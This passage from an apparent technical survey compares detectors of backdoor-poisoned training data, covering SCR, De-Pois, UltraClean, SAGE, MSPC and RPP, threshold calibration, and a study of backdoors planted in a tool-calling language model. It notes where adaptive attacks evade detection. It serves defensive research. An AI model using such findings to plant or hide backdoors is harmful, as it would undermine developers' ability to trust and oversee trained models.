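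However, ASSET did worse than TellTale in later tests by Gao and colleagues. Pan and colleagues found that ASSET's true positive rate fell as low as 36% against attackers who knew every detail of the defence, but stayed above 83% when the attackers did not know which network designs the defender used.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a defender could obtain ASSET's clean reference set by inspection or with Meta-Sift. Their main experiments used 1,000 clean images from the benchmark's separate test set, so the results do not show how well ASSET works with a reference set extracted from poisoned data.

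### Rebuilding examples from clean ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use a labelled reference of 30 clean images per class. Their detector, SCR, first trains a network on the suspect data and computes the representations of all the images. It then tries to rebuild each suspect representation h as a mixture of the clean representations hⱼ in the same class:

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²

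The mixing weights αⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term discourages a mixture from relying on only a few images. The residual is the part of h that the best mixture cannot reproduce.

Ignoring the second term, suppose a class has two clean references, with representations (0, 0) and (4, 0). A poisoned image at (3, 2) is closest to a mixture of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. That mixture is (3, 0), so the residual is (0, 2). Subtracting the class mean, (2, 0), would leave (1, 2), whose first coordinate is ordinary variation between clean images. When Yang and colleagues replaced the mixtures with class means, the average true positive rate fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

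Even a clean image can have a large residual, because 30 clean photos cannot cover every way a dog may look. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It fits two bell curves to the residuals of each class, one centred on zero and the other on a shifted point. SCR examines a class further only if that class's shift is much larger than is typical of the other classes. It then flags the images in that class whose residuals extend much further in the direction of the shift than those of the clean references.

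Comparing classes prevents many false alarms. Without this step, SCR's average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. The full method removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. But they designed it for attacks with a single target class, and if an attack shifted many classes at once, perhaps none would stand out.

The table compares SCR with two detectors that need no clean examples. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the label of the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images. Most attacks poisoned 1% or 5% of the data.

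| Dataset | Attacks | SCR: average TPR | FPR | FLARE: average TPR | FPR | SPECTRE: average TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 41.25% | 10.25% | 85.95% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 52.69% | 1.08% | 65.58% | 0.59% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 33.26% | 0.25% | 66.13% | 0.29% |

SCR's true positive rate was at least 98.2% in every attack, although its false positive rate reached 5.9% in one. FLARE did far worse than in its original tests, which used a 10% poisoning rate. In seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, it found at most 7% of the poisoned samples. This agrees with Hou and colleagues' warning about low poisoning rates.

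Yang and colleagues' main results for SCR all assume a clean reference, and none test a contaminated or automatically extracted one. A poisoned image in the reference could weaken detection in two ways. If its representation were also near (3, 2), SCR could rebuild the suspect image from it and leave almost no residual. It would also raise the threshold for flagging. If the scores of 30 clean references have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, SCR's formula puts the threshold at about 2.5. Replacing one of them with a poisoned image that scores 10 would raise it to about 5.5.

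Meta-Sift could in principle supply the reference, but the two methods may not work well together. A reference of thirty images per class would take 3,000 images for CIFAR-100, or 6% of the training set, which is slightly more than the share Meta-Sift could select reliably in the clean-label attack on traffic signs. Meta-Sift also seems more likely to select consistent images, while SCR needs references that cover the variety within each class. SCR might therefore have large residuals on unusual clean images even if every selected image were clean.

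## Neural filters that separate poisoned from clean inputs

A neural filter is a neural network that classifies examples as poisoned or clean. A classifier usually learns from many labelled examples of each class. To train a filter this way, a defender with the road-sign dataset would need photos already marked "poisoned" and "clean", and having those would leave little need for the filter.

Designers of neural filters get the training signal from other sources. The defender can make imitation poison, generate extra clean data, measure how a network trained on the suspect data responds to small changes in an image, or rely on a few verified examples. For text, the defender can use a language model to classify examples, as the section on language-model training text describes. The choice of source affects what the filter learns. A filter trained on photos with pasted white squares might learn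 to recognise manipulated photos in general or only white squares.

### Imitation poison

The frequency detector, which Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) describe in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, learns from poisoned images that the defender makes. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and examines those waves rather than the pixels themselves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the image, and high-frequency waves describe abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

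For a row of two pixels, the transform gives their sum (the low frequency) and their difference (the high frequency), apart from scaling. Two neighbouring pixels of sky might have brightness values of 100 and 102, a difference of 2, while two at the edge of a pasted white square might have values of 100 and 255, a difference of 155. Most colours in a photo change gradually, so low frequencies dominate. Zeng and colleagues found unusually strong high frequencies with all eight triggers they examined. Pasted patches have sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

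They trained the detector as follows:

1. Take a set of clean images and make an altered copy of each.
2. Make the alterations at random from five kinds: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, noise, a shadow, or a faint overlay of another image.
3. Apply the cosine transform to the originals and the copies.
4. Train a small network to tell them apart.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the detector on triggers that were not in its training data. Its average true positive rate across CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a set of celebrity faces was 98.5%. A filter trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels detected between 0% and 72% of the poisoned images, depending on the trigger, so most of the improvement came from the transform.

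Half of the images in each test set were poisoned, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would if poisoning were rarer. The reported accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. If 1% of CIFAR-10 were poisoned, a 2.3% rate would wrongly flag about 1,140 clean images, more than twice the number of poisoned ones.

The detector needs clean images to alter but no verified poison, and the main tests used the full clean training set of each dataset. The same detector failed in the Meta-Sift experiments when one of its 100 reference images was poisoned. A defender without clean images from the same source could train on a public dataset instead. Zeng and colleagues tried this by training on CIFAR-10 and testing on traffic signs. The detector still found at least 96% of the images with each trigger, but its accuracy of about 68% implies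 that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. It had probably learned the frequencies typical of CIFAR-10 photos, which differ from those of clean traffic signs.

Further training on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered copies reduced the false positive rate to about 17%, but it also reduced the true positive rate for a blended-image trigger from 96% to 46%. So a public dataset can replace most, but not all, of the trusted reference.

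### Generated clean data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, avoid imitation poison. Their filter learns only from clean data, so in principle it does not matter which attack produced the poison. By default De-Pois requires a trusted clean set equal to 20% of the training data, which it enlarges with a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks trained against each other: a generator produces images from random numbers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. De-Pois has five steps:

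1. Train such a pair on the trusted images and their labels, so that the generator can produce an image for a given class.
2. Classify the generated images with another network, the authenticator, and feed its loss back into the training of the pair. This is meant to make the generated images more varied and realistic.
3. Generate images until they and the trusted ones together equal the original dataset in number.
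4. Train a second pair on this enlarged set and keep its discriminator, called the mimic model. It gives each labelled image a score, which tends to be higher for clean images.
5. Flag every image whose score falls below a threshold.

The threshold is the mean score of the enlarged set minus 1.96 standard deviations. For CIFAR-10 this was

−0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 = −0.986

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of clean images fall below such a threshold. A defender who trusts 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and filters the other 40,000 would therefore expect to lose about 1,000 clean images even if none were poisoned.

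Chen and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines recall (the share of positive examples that a classifier finds) with precision (the share of its positive decisions that are correct). In the abstract, both measures average above 0.9 across four kinds of attack. In the detailed results for a 20% poisoning rate and 20% trusted data, the averages are lower, at 0.85 for accuracy and 0.87 for F1. F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the attack.

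Some of these figures may say little about finding poison. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.869, recall was 0.938 and F1 was 0.923. Together they determine what share of the tested images counted as positive:

share = (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × recall × (1 − F1)) ≈ 0.84

At a 20% poisoning rate, only clean images could make up 84% of the total, so F1 seems to measure how well De-Pois recognised clean images. If so, De-Pois found only about half of the poisoned images in this test, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had an F1 of about 0.91.

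De-Pois also needs a large trusted set. When Chen and colleagues reduced the set from 5% of the training data to 0.5% (from 2,500 images to 250 for CIFAR-10), accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 on average over three attacks. Performance also fell when the trusted images did not cover every class. The generator can produce many more images, but it learns about clean data only from the trusted set.

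Generating images takes a lot of computation too. On a consumer graphics card, De-Pois took 544 seconds to generate 500 CIFAR-10 images and 654 seconds per 500 images to train the mimic model. If both times grow in proportion to the number of images, generating 40,000 images would take about 12 hours, and training the mimic model on 50,000 would take about 18 hours. Scoring 1,000 images then takes a tenth of a second.

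*Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) later tested the filter and found that an attacker who knows its design can get poisoned inputs past it. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) also uses discriminators as filters, and compares a calibrated threshold with one fixed at zero.

### Responses of the suspect network

*UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023) uses the network trained on the poisoned data as the filter, because that network has already learned the trigger. The method therefore needs neither clean data nor imitation poison. Zhao and Lao assume that a trigger adds fine detail foreign to the image, and that removing fine detail changes the network's output more for a poisoned image than for a clean one.

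UltraClean first trains a network on the suspect dataset. It then makes two denoised copies of every training image. One replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. The other replaces it with a weighted average that favours pixels with similar surroundings. The network computes class probabilities v for the original image and v₁ and v₂ for the copies, and the image's score is

s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

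where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the network classifies pictures as "dog" or "cat", and a poisoned picture gets probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If the copies get 0.30 and 0.70, and 0.40 and 0.60, the score is 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4. A clean picture whose copies get almost the same probabilities as the original might score 0.1. UltraClean removes a fixed share of the images, starting with the highest scores, and the defender retrains on the rest.

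Zhao and Lao tested four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. When UltraClean removed 30% of the images, it found between 94.4% and 99.8% of the poisoned ones, and attack success rates fell from at least 97% to at most 3.1%. Results varied much more for clean-label attacks. The table shows three of these attacks when the defender searches the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Share of data removed | TPR | ASR before | ASR after |
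|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German traffic signs | 10% | 9.5% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| German traffic signs | 30% | 39.9% | 51.5% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 57.3% | 48.0% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet | 4% | 83.5% | 48.0% | 0.0% |

On traffic signs, UltraClean did no better than chance when it removed 10% of the data and only slightly better at 30%. The attack success rate still fell below 2%, but accuracy on clean signs dropped from 95.5% to 88.5%. The ImageNet result is the most impressive because only 400 of more than a million images were poisoned. However, UltraClean removed 1% of the images and caught only 229 of the poisoned ones, so at least 97% of the images it removed were clean.

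Spectral signatures mostly missed this ImageNet attack, even when the defender knew which class to search. Given the same information, UltraClean found between 72% and 100% of the poisoned images in each of ten target classes.

Denoising alone does not remove a backdoor. When Zhao and Lao trained networks directly on denoised images, one attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. UltraClean instead scores each image by how much denoising changes the network's output, so it might miss triggers that survive denoising. A tennis ball in a dog photo, for example, remains a tennis ball after denoising, so the output may hardly change. A clean image could also get a high score if the network recognises it by fine texture, such as fur. Losing such images seems to matter little on CIFAR-10, where removing 30% of an unpoisoned dataset lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

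### A few verified examples

SAGE's reference has only 22 verified images, and a network trained on so few would memorise them. Han and colleagues therefore train the network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. At each step, some images serve as references, and the network predicts the classes of other images by averaging the references' labels, giving more weight to references with more similar representations. This training uses no poisoned images and brings the representations of images in the same class closer together.

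When SAGE searches for poison, the network stays fixed and the 22 verified images become the references. If gⱼ is the value of reference j (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), the score of a suspect image i is the weighted vote

score(i) = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Here sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The scale τ is learned during training and determines how strongly the most similar references dominate.

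Suppose there are three references and τ is 3.5. The suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned reference and similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to two clean ones:

| Reference | gⱼ | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 1 | 0.9 | exp(3.15) = 23.3 |
| Clean | 0 | 0.7 | exp(2.45) = 11.6 |
| Clean | 0 | 0.5 | exp(1.75) = 5.8 |

The score is 23.3 / (23.3 + 11.6 + 5.8) = 0.57, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so SAGE removes the image. With τ at 13, the score would be 0.93.

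Han and colleagues report a learned scale, τ, of about 13 in an experiment on the size of the representation and about 3.5 in one on the number of references. The difference matters because the actual reference set has 20 clean images and only two poisoned ones. If a suspect image is equally similar to all the clean references and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its similarity to the poisoned references must exceed its similarity to the clean ones by ln(10)/τ for the two to outweigh the 20. This margin is 0.66 if τ is 3.5 and 0.18 if τ is 13.

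Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three single-target clean-label attacks at three strengths each, including the experiment used earlier to explain true and false positive rates. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 1.5% and 2.0% of the dataset, and between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The attack success rate was at most 5%, or one success in 20 attempts. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this was enough to reduce the attack success rate from 30% to 10%.

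SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoor attacks that each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success rates, with accuracy on clean images in the last row.

| Trigger | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimised pattern | 91.2% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Small patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Blended image | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
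| Wave pattern | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.5–94.3% | 45.9–55.1% |

FLARE had the lowest attack success rates, but it left the trained network too inaccurate to be of much use. SAGE preserved accuracy much better, but the backdoor still worked between 13% and 46% of the time, which is a serious threat. Han and colleagues report only for the single-target attacks how many poisoned images SAGE found, so it is unclear whether SAGE missed many of them or just a few that were enough to keep the backdoor working.

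SAGE takes little computation. Training the network took about 30 minutes, and Han and colleagues reused the trained network for every attack. Checking 50,000 images then took four minutes. Verifying examples remains laborious, and the choice of clean examples matters as much as their number. When they were drawn at random, instead of two from each class, SAGE removed at least six times as many clean images and needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned.

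The verified poison also came from the attack that SAGE then had to detect. The results therefore show that SAGE can find more poison of a kind the defender has already discovered. If a dataset contained poison from two attackers and the defender had found examples from only one, SAGE would have nothing to compare the other's poison with. Even against a single attacker, SAGE depends on the poisoned images resembling one another.

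### Signs of manipulation or artefacts of the training attacks

The tests of the frequency detector are the most direct evidence on whether a filter learns to recognise manipulation in general. None of the test triggers appeared in its training data, but some closely resembled the imitation poison used there. The training images included random white rectangles and faint overlays, and the test triggers included a white square and a blended picture. Zeng and colleagues chose the training alterations because they follow the same general methods as known attacks. The 98.5% result therefore mostly measures whether the detector generalises within those methods.

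They also chose the detector's design by comparing networks of different sizes on the test triggers. On CIFAR-10, networks with five and six convolutional layers had almost the same training accuracy (98.58% and 98.64%), but the five-layer network found 77% of the images with a white square, while the six-layer network found 91%. For another trigger, the rates were 83% and 100%. A defender who had only the imitation poison would have had no reason to prefer the larger network, and could have chosen a much weaker filter.

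Zeng and colleagues then tested triggers designed to leave no high-frequency artefacts, and the detector found only 55% of the traffic signs that carried one. Further training helped, but how much depended on the trigger used. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on one such trigger reached 96% accuracy on it but still failed on the others. Training on the trigger most similar to clean images gave only 82% accuracy on that trigger, but the detector also found 89% of the images with unseen triggers of the same kind. A filter thus seems to learn more from difficult imitation poison than from easy examples, though these triggers all belonged to a single family.

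*TraceGuard* (2026) argues that filters should rely on properties an attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. Sharp edges do not qualify, because a backdoor can work without them. De-Pois looks for any departure from clean data, which is more general, but an input can differ from clean data without having been manipulated. The poison's effect on a trained network is a better property to use, since a backdoor with no effect is harmless.

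UltraClean comes closest to using that effect, but measures it only through denoising. To evade it, an attacker would have to make a trigger that survives denoising, which may be much easier than making one the network does not respond to. When Zhao and Lao altered one of their clean-label attacks to make it harder to detect, UltraClean still found 71% to 89% of the poison, but the attack then succeeded 22% to 48% of the time.

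## Setting a threshold when the amount of poison is unknown

Most of the detectors described so far give each training example a suspicion score. To clean the dataset, the defender also needs a threshold above which to discard examples. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as finding as much poison as possible while keeping the false positive rate below a chosen limit. A defender can't find the best threshold by trial and error, because measuring the share of poison found or the false positive rate requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender does not even know whether the dataset contains any poison.

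### Three threshold rules

The simplest rule, which spectral signatures and SPECTRE use, is to discard a fixed share of the examples, starting with the most suspicious. Suppose the defender discards 7.5% of a dataset of 50,000 images, or 3,750 images. If 500 images are poisoned, at least 3,250 of the discarded ones are clean. If 5,000 are poisoned, at least 1,250 of them stay in the dataset, however good the scores are. If there is no poison, the defender loses 3,750 clean images. Pan and colleagues found that the scores of poisoned and clean examples often overlap, which makes the results very sensitive to the estimated poisoning rate. A wrong share does less harm if the defender discards nothing at that stage, as in Zhao and Wressnegger's first split.

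Another rule is to cut at a gap between two groups of scores or representations. The result on a dataset without poison depends on whether the algorithm can return a single group. Activation clustering always splits a class in two, so it can discard many clean images from such a dataset. TellTale uses an algorithm that can return a single group.

Some detectors use a score with a natural midpoint, so the threshold can be fixed in advance. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao et al., 2024) describes one called MSPC. It builds on an earlier finding that when all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by 2, 3 or more, a network often keeps its prediction if the image is poisoned but tends to change it if the image is clean. MSPC makes 11 such copies of each image, using a mask to keep mainly the part where the trigger seems to be. Each copy counts as +1 if the prediction stays the same and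 −1 if it changes, and the score is the average. If the prediction stays the same for eight copies and changes for three, the score is (8 − 3)/11 ≈ 0.45. MSPC flags every image that scores above 0, so the defender needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the poisoning rate.

However, clean images can also score above 0. In seven attacks on CIFAR-10, MSPC found between 88% and 100% of the poison but also flagged 10% to 16% of the clean images. On two datasets with more classes, it flagged at most 0.6% of the clean images. If MSPC flags clean images at the same rate when there is no poison, it would discard between 5,000 and 8,000 images from an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. After a patch attack, removing the flagged images and retraining lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 81.4%. UltraClean removed even more images with almost no loss of accuracy, so the loss seems to depend on which images the detector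 removes and how the defender trains the network.

The third rule is to calibrate the threshold on data presumed clean. Suppose low scores are suspicious, and the defender has 100 clean examples and accepts a false positive rate of about 5%. The defender sets the threshold at the sixth lowest score among these examples. If a new clean example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the others, so the chance that the detector flags it is 6/101, or 5.9%. This method, called conformal calibration, works without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

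A calibrated detector flags some clean examples by design, and would flag about 2,970 images (5.9%) in an unpoisoned dataset of 50,000. Since the defender knows roughly how many to expect, a much larger number would be evidence of an attack. But 5.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 100 calibration examples, the actual rate typically differs from that average by about 2.3 percentage points, or 1,170 images, so a defender could notice 5,000 extra flagged images but probably not 500.

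The calibration data may also contain poison. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem and proposes removing likely outliers before setting the threshold. Suppose every poisoned example scores lower than every clean one. If up to five of the 100 calibration examples are poisoned, the threshold, which is the sixth-lowest score, still comes from a clean example, and the detector finds all the poison. If ten are poisoned, the threshold falls among the poisoned scores, and the detector finds only about 6/11, or 55%, of the poison. Calibration can therefore work with a little poison, at least when the scores separate well. But calibrating on a random sample of the suspect data in effect applies the first rule again, because the threshold then removes roughly a fixed share of that data.

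*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) calibrates its threshold to limit missed poison instead of false alarms. Its detector for captioned images first collects pairs that are probably poisoned, then sets the threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of similar poison. If the dataset contains no poison, the collected pairs are all clean, and the guarantee does not limit how many other pairs the detector flags.

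### When most flagged examples are clean

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. It finds about 237 of the poisoned examples. It also flags 2% of the 999,750 clean ones, or 19,995. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is then

237 / 20,232 ≈ 1.2%

If 5% of the examples were poisoned, the same detector would find 47,500 of the 50,000 poisoned ones and flag 19,000 clean ones, for a precision of 71%. Its detection and false-positive rates are the same in both cases, so a test at a high poisoning rate can make a detector look far more useful than it would be when poison is rare.

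How much this matters depends on what the defender does next. Discarding 20,232 examples removes about 2% of the data, which a developer may accept. But a defender who wants to inspect the flagged examples by hand, or trace them to whoever supplied them, would have to go through about 85 for each poisoned one.

Some evidence suggests that attackers can succeed with such small shares. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a backdoor in a language model that calls software tools. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. No run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when the poison made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. These runs used at most 3,181 clean examples, so they don't show that 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough in a dataset of a million. If they were, precision in the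 example above would rise only to about 4.5%.

To reach a precision of 50% with 250 poisoned examples, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.024%. Calibrating on 100 clean examples cannot guarantee such a low rate. Even if the defender sets the threshold at the lowest score among those examples, a new clean example has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower. To guarantee 0.024%, the defender would need about 4,200 clean examples, and the stricter threshold might miss much of the poison.

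### RPP and its decision rule

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal calibration with a score based on random noise. It assumes that a network which has learned a trigger keeps predicting the attacker's class for poisoned images covered in noise, while its predictions for clean images change more. UltraClean assumes nearly the opposite of denoising, which should affect poisoned images more than clean ones. Both assumptions could hold for the same trigger, because adding noise and smoothing away detail change an image in different ways.

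RPP first trains a network on the suspect data. For each image x, it adds random noise ε to every pixel and measures the largest change in the probability of any class. It does this three times and takes the average:

score(x) = average of max |p(x) − p(x + ε)|

Suppose a poisoned image gets a probability of 0.98 for "speed limit" and its noisy copies get 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96. If no other class changes more, the score is (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.02)/3 = 0.02. A clean image whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.55 scores 0.50. RPP computes the same score for 100 clean calibration images and flags every suspect image whose score is at or below the sixth-lowest calibration score. RPP therefore needs a small trusted reference, but no estimate of the poisoning rate.

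Lin and colleagues state that the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen rate and n is the number of calibration images. For α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is about 6%. Any guarantee of detection needs such a limit. *CBD* (2023), an earlier work on certifying detectors of poisoned models, points out that a detector that always raised an alarm would detect every attack.

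In Lin and colleagues' test on held-out clean images, the false positive rate stayed between 4.0% and 5.5% with 100 calibration images. They describe these figures as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but the 95th percentile of the distribution in their proof is about 10%, so the figures look more like averages. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, the false positive rate was above 6% for seven of ten attacks and reached 19.6%. This may be because the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images. Its predictions may be steadier on images it has seen, which would lower the scores of clean suspect images and break the assumption that both sets behave alike.

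RPP also depends on the network having learned the backdoor. Against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, RPP found 88.1% of the poisoned images after 20 epochs of training and 98.5% after 100. Training took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and scoring 50,000 images at the reported speed would take about another 14 minutes.

### What the certificate guarantees

Lin and colleagues call RPP certified because they give a condition under which it is supposed to detect a poisoned image with certainty. The condition concerns the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes:

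‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability the network gives to the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and p̄ is an upper limit on how often the network classifies noisy copies of the trigger-free image as that class. The poisoned image's score is at most ζ. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, for example 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.64.

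The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class. In four attacks on CIFAR-10, this held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images. Lin and colleagues can't observe ζ directly, so they set it to RPP's threshold.

With σ = 1, p = 0.98, p̄ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.4, the trigger must have a size of at least 1.85. But the published proof does not establish that RPP detects such a trigger. For a trigger of size 2, it shows only that the poisoned image's score is at least 0.34. RPP flags scores of 0.4 or less, so a guarantee would need an upper limit on the score. The proof allows a score of 0.36, which RPP would flag, but also 0.9, which it would miss. Setting ζ to the threshold assumes that the score is below the threshold, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

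The argument does show the converse, that any image RPP flags must meet the size condition. Even a valid certificate would be hard for a defender to use on a suspect image, because calculating it requires knowing the trigger and the attacker's class. The evidence for RPP is therefore mainly experimental.

### Unequal class sizes

Lin and colleagues designed RPP for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. They kept one CIFAR-10 class large, made the other nine smaller and chose the large class as the attacker's target. Networks trained on such data already favour the large class, and the same number of poisoned images produced a higher attack success rate. The table shows true positive rates for a patch attack, with false positive rates after the slash.

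| Largest class compared with the others | Activation clustering | ASSET | RPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same size | 97.8% / 2.8% | 89.9% / 17.8% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| 2 times | 56.1% / 16.1% | 53.3% / 31.4% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 10 times | 50.8% / 3.8% | 60.0% / 6.9% | 96.7% / 3.2% |
| 100 times | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 9.2% |
| 200 times | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.3% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

Methods that compare groups of examples do badly when most groups are tiny. RPP instead scores each image separately and adapts its threshold to the network. On photos of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.5 with equal classes but about 0.001 when one class was 200 times larger than the others. Using 0.5 on the imbalanced dataset would have flagged many more clean images.

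RPP still got worse as class sizes became less equal. At a ratio of 200, it found between 41.5% and 83.3% of the poison across the ten attacks. Against two attacks designed to evade it, RPP found at least 90% of the poison with equal classes but only 46.5% and 59.7% at a ratio of 200. Lin and colleagues also warn that unrepresentative calibration images can lead to more false alarms in some classes than in others.

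### Rankings that depend on the attack

The next table comes from the comparison on CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes. BadNets is a patch attack, Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and the two adaptive attacks are meant to make poisoned and clean representations harder to separate. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | Uses clean data | BadNets | Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Blend | Narcissus |
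|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation clustering | No | 97.8% / 2.8% | 91.7% / 6.6% | 88.0% / 9.3% | 9.3% / 26.7% |
| Spectral signatures | No | 93.1% / 5.6% | 85.9% / 6.7% | 83.6% / 8.2% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| Loss-based isolation | No | 86.4% / 3.9% | 55.8% / 3.6% | 50.2% / 3.9% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
| MSPC | No | 92.2% / 22.7% | 80.3% / 29.6% | 84.4% / 18.5% | 82.4% / 23.6% |
| CT | Yes | 93.9% / 8.7% | 84.0% / 4.3% | 86.7% / 6.5% | 22.1% / 17.5% |
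| ASSET | Yes | 89.9% / 17.8% | 55.7% / 21.3% | 80.3% / 10.6% | 92.1% / 4.3% |
| RPP | Yes | 98.5% / 5.9% | 92.2% / 6.0% | 89.0% / 10.4% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

RPP used 100 clean images. Lin and colleagues ran each of the other detectors with its recommended settings. ASSET used 1,000 unlabelled clean images in its own main experiments, and CT needs 250 to 2,000 labelled clean images for CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues' CT gives clean images random labels and trains a network on them together with the suspect data. This prevents the network from learning the ordinary classes, so the suspect examples whose given labels it still predicts are probably poisoned.

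Activation clustering did better than ASSET against BadNets, but against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it did worse than random selection because it flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. ASSET is not reliable against every clean-label attack either, since it found only 52.9% of the poisoned images in Sleeper Agent. Among the detectors that use no clean data, MSPC had the most consistent results, but it flagged about a fifth or more of the clean images in all four attacks.

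Activation clustering also found most of the poison in the two adaptive attacks, which is surprising for a method that relies on separation. Lin and colleagues give no poisoning rate for this comparison, although they used 0.3% in several other experiments. They required only that each attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

Pal and colleagues tested Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 at a stated rate of 0.3%, or about 150 images. They ran loss-based isolation and STRIP, but not activation clustering. STRIP blends other images into a suspect one and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Loss-based isolation had an AUROC of 45% and STRIP had one of 14%, both worse than guessing. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, STRIP found 87.6% of the Adaptive-Blend poison at a false positive rate of 20.5%. These different results suggest that one version of the attack was harder to detect than the other.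 More poison or a stronger trigger would help an attack pass the 90% mark, and could also make the poison easier to separate. Lin and colleagues also randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, while Pal and colleagues did not.

Activation clustering's results vary widely even for ordinary attacks. It found 96.4% of the poison in Lin and colleagues' blended-image attack, but none in the one Hou and colleagues ran at a poisoning rate of 10%. The 88.0% for Adaptive-Blend is therefore weak evidence that activation clustering can withstand attacks on separation, especially at low poisoning rates.

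## Using heatmaps of predictions to find poison

Most of the detectors described so far list suspicious examples without showing what is wrong with them. An inspector may overlook the small yellow square that caused a photo to be flagged. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For a picture, the scores form a heatmap in which the most influential pixels are brightest. If a network classifies a stop sign as "speed limit" because of a yellow square, the heatmap should be brightest on the square.

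Heatmaps could make detection more efficient by reducing computation, the number of verified examples needed, or the amount of human inspection. A method that reduces one of these can increase another. For example, a detector that runs for days may save an inspector weeks of work, while one that needs no verified examples may require a person to judge every result.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

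Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's score for one class and distributes that score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its input. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to neuron j in the next layer, the relevance of i is

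Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

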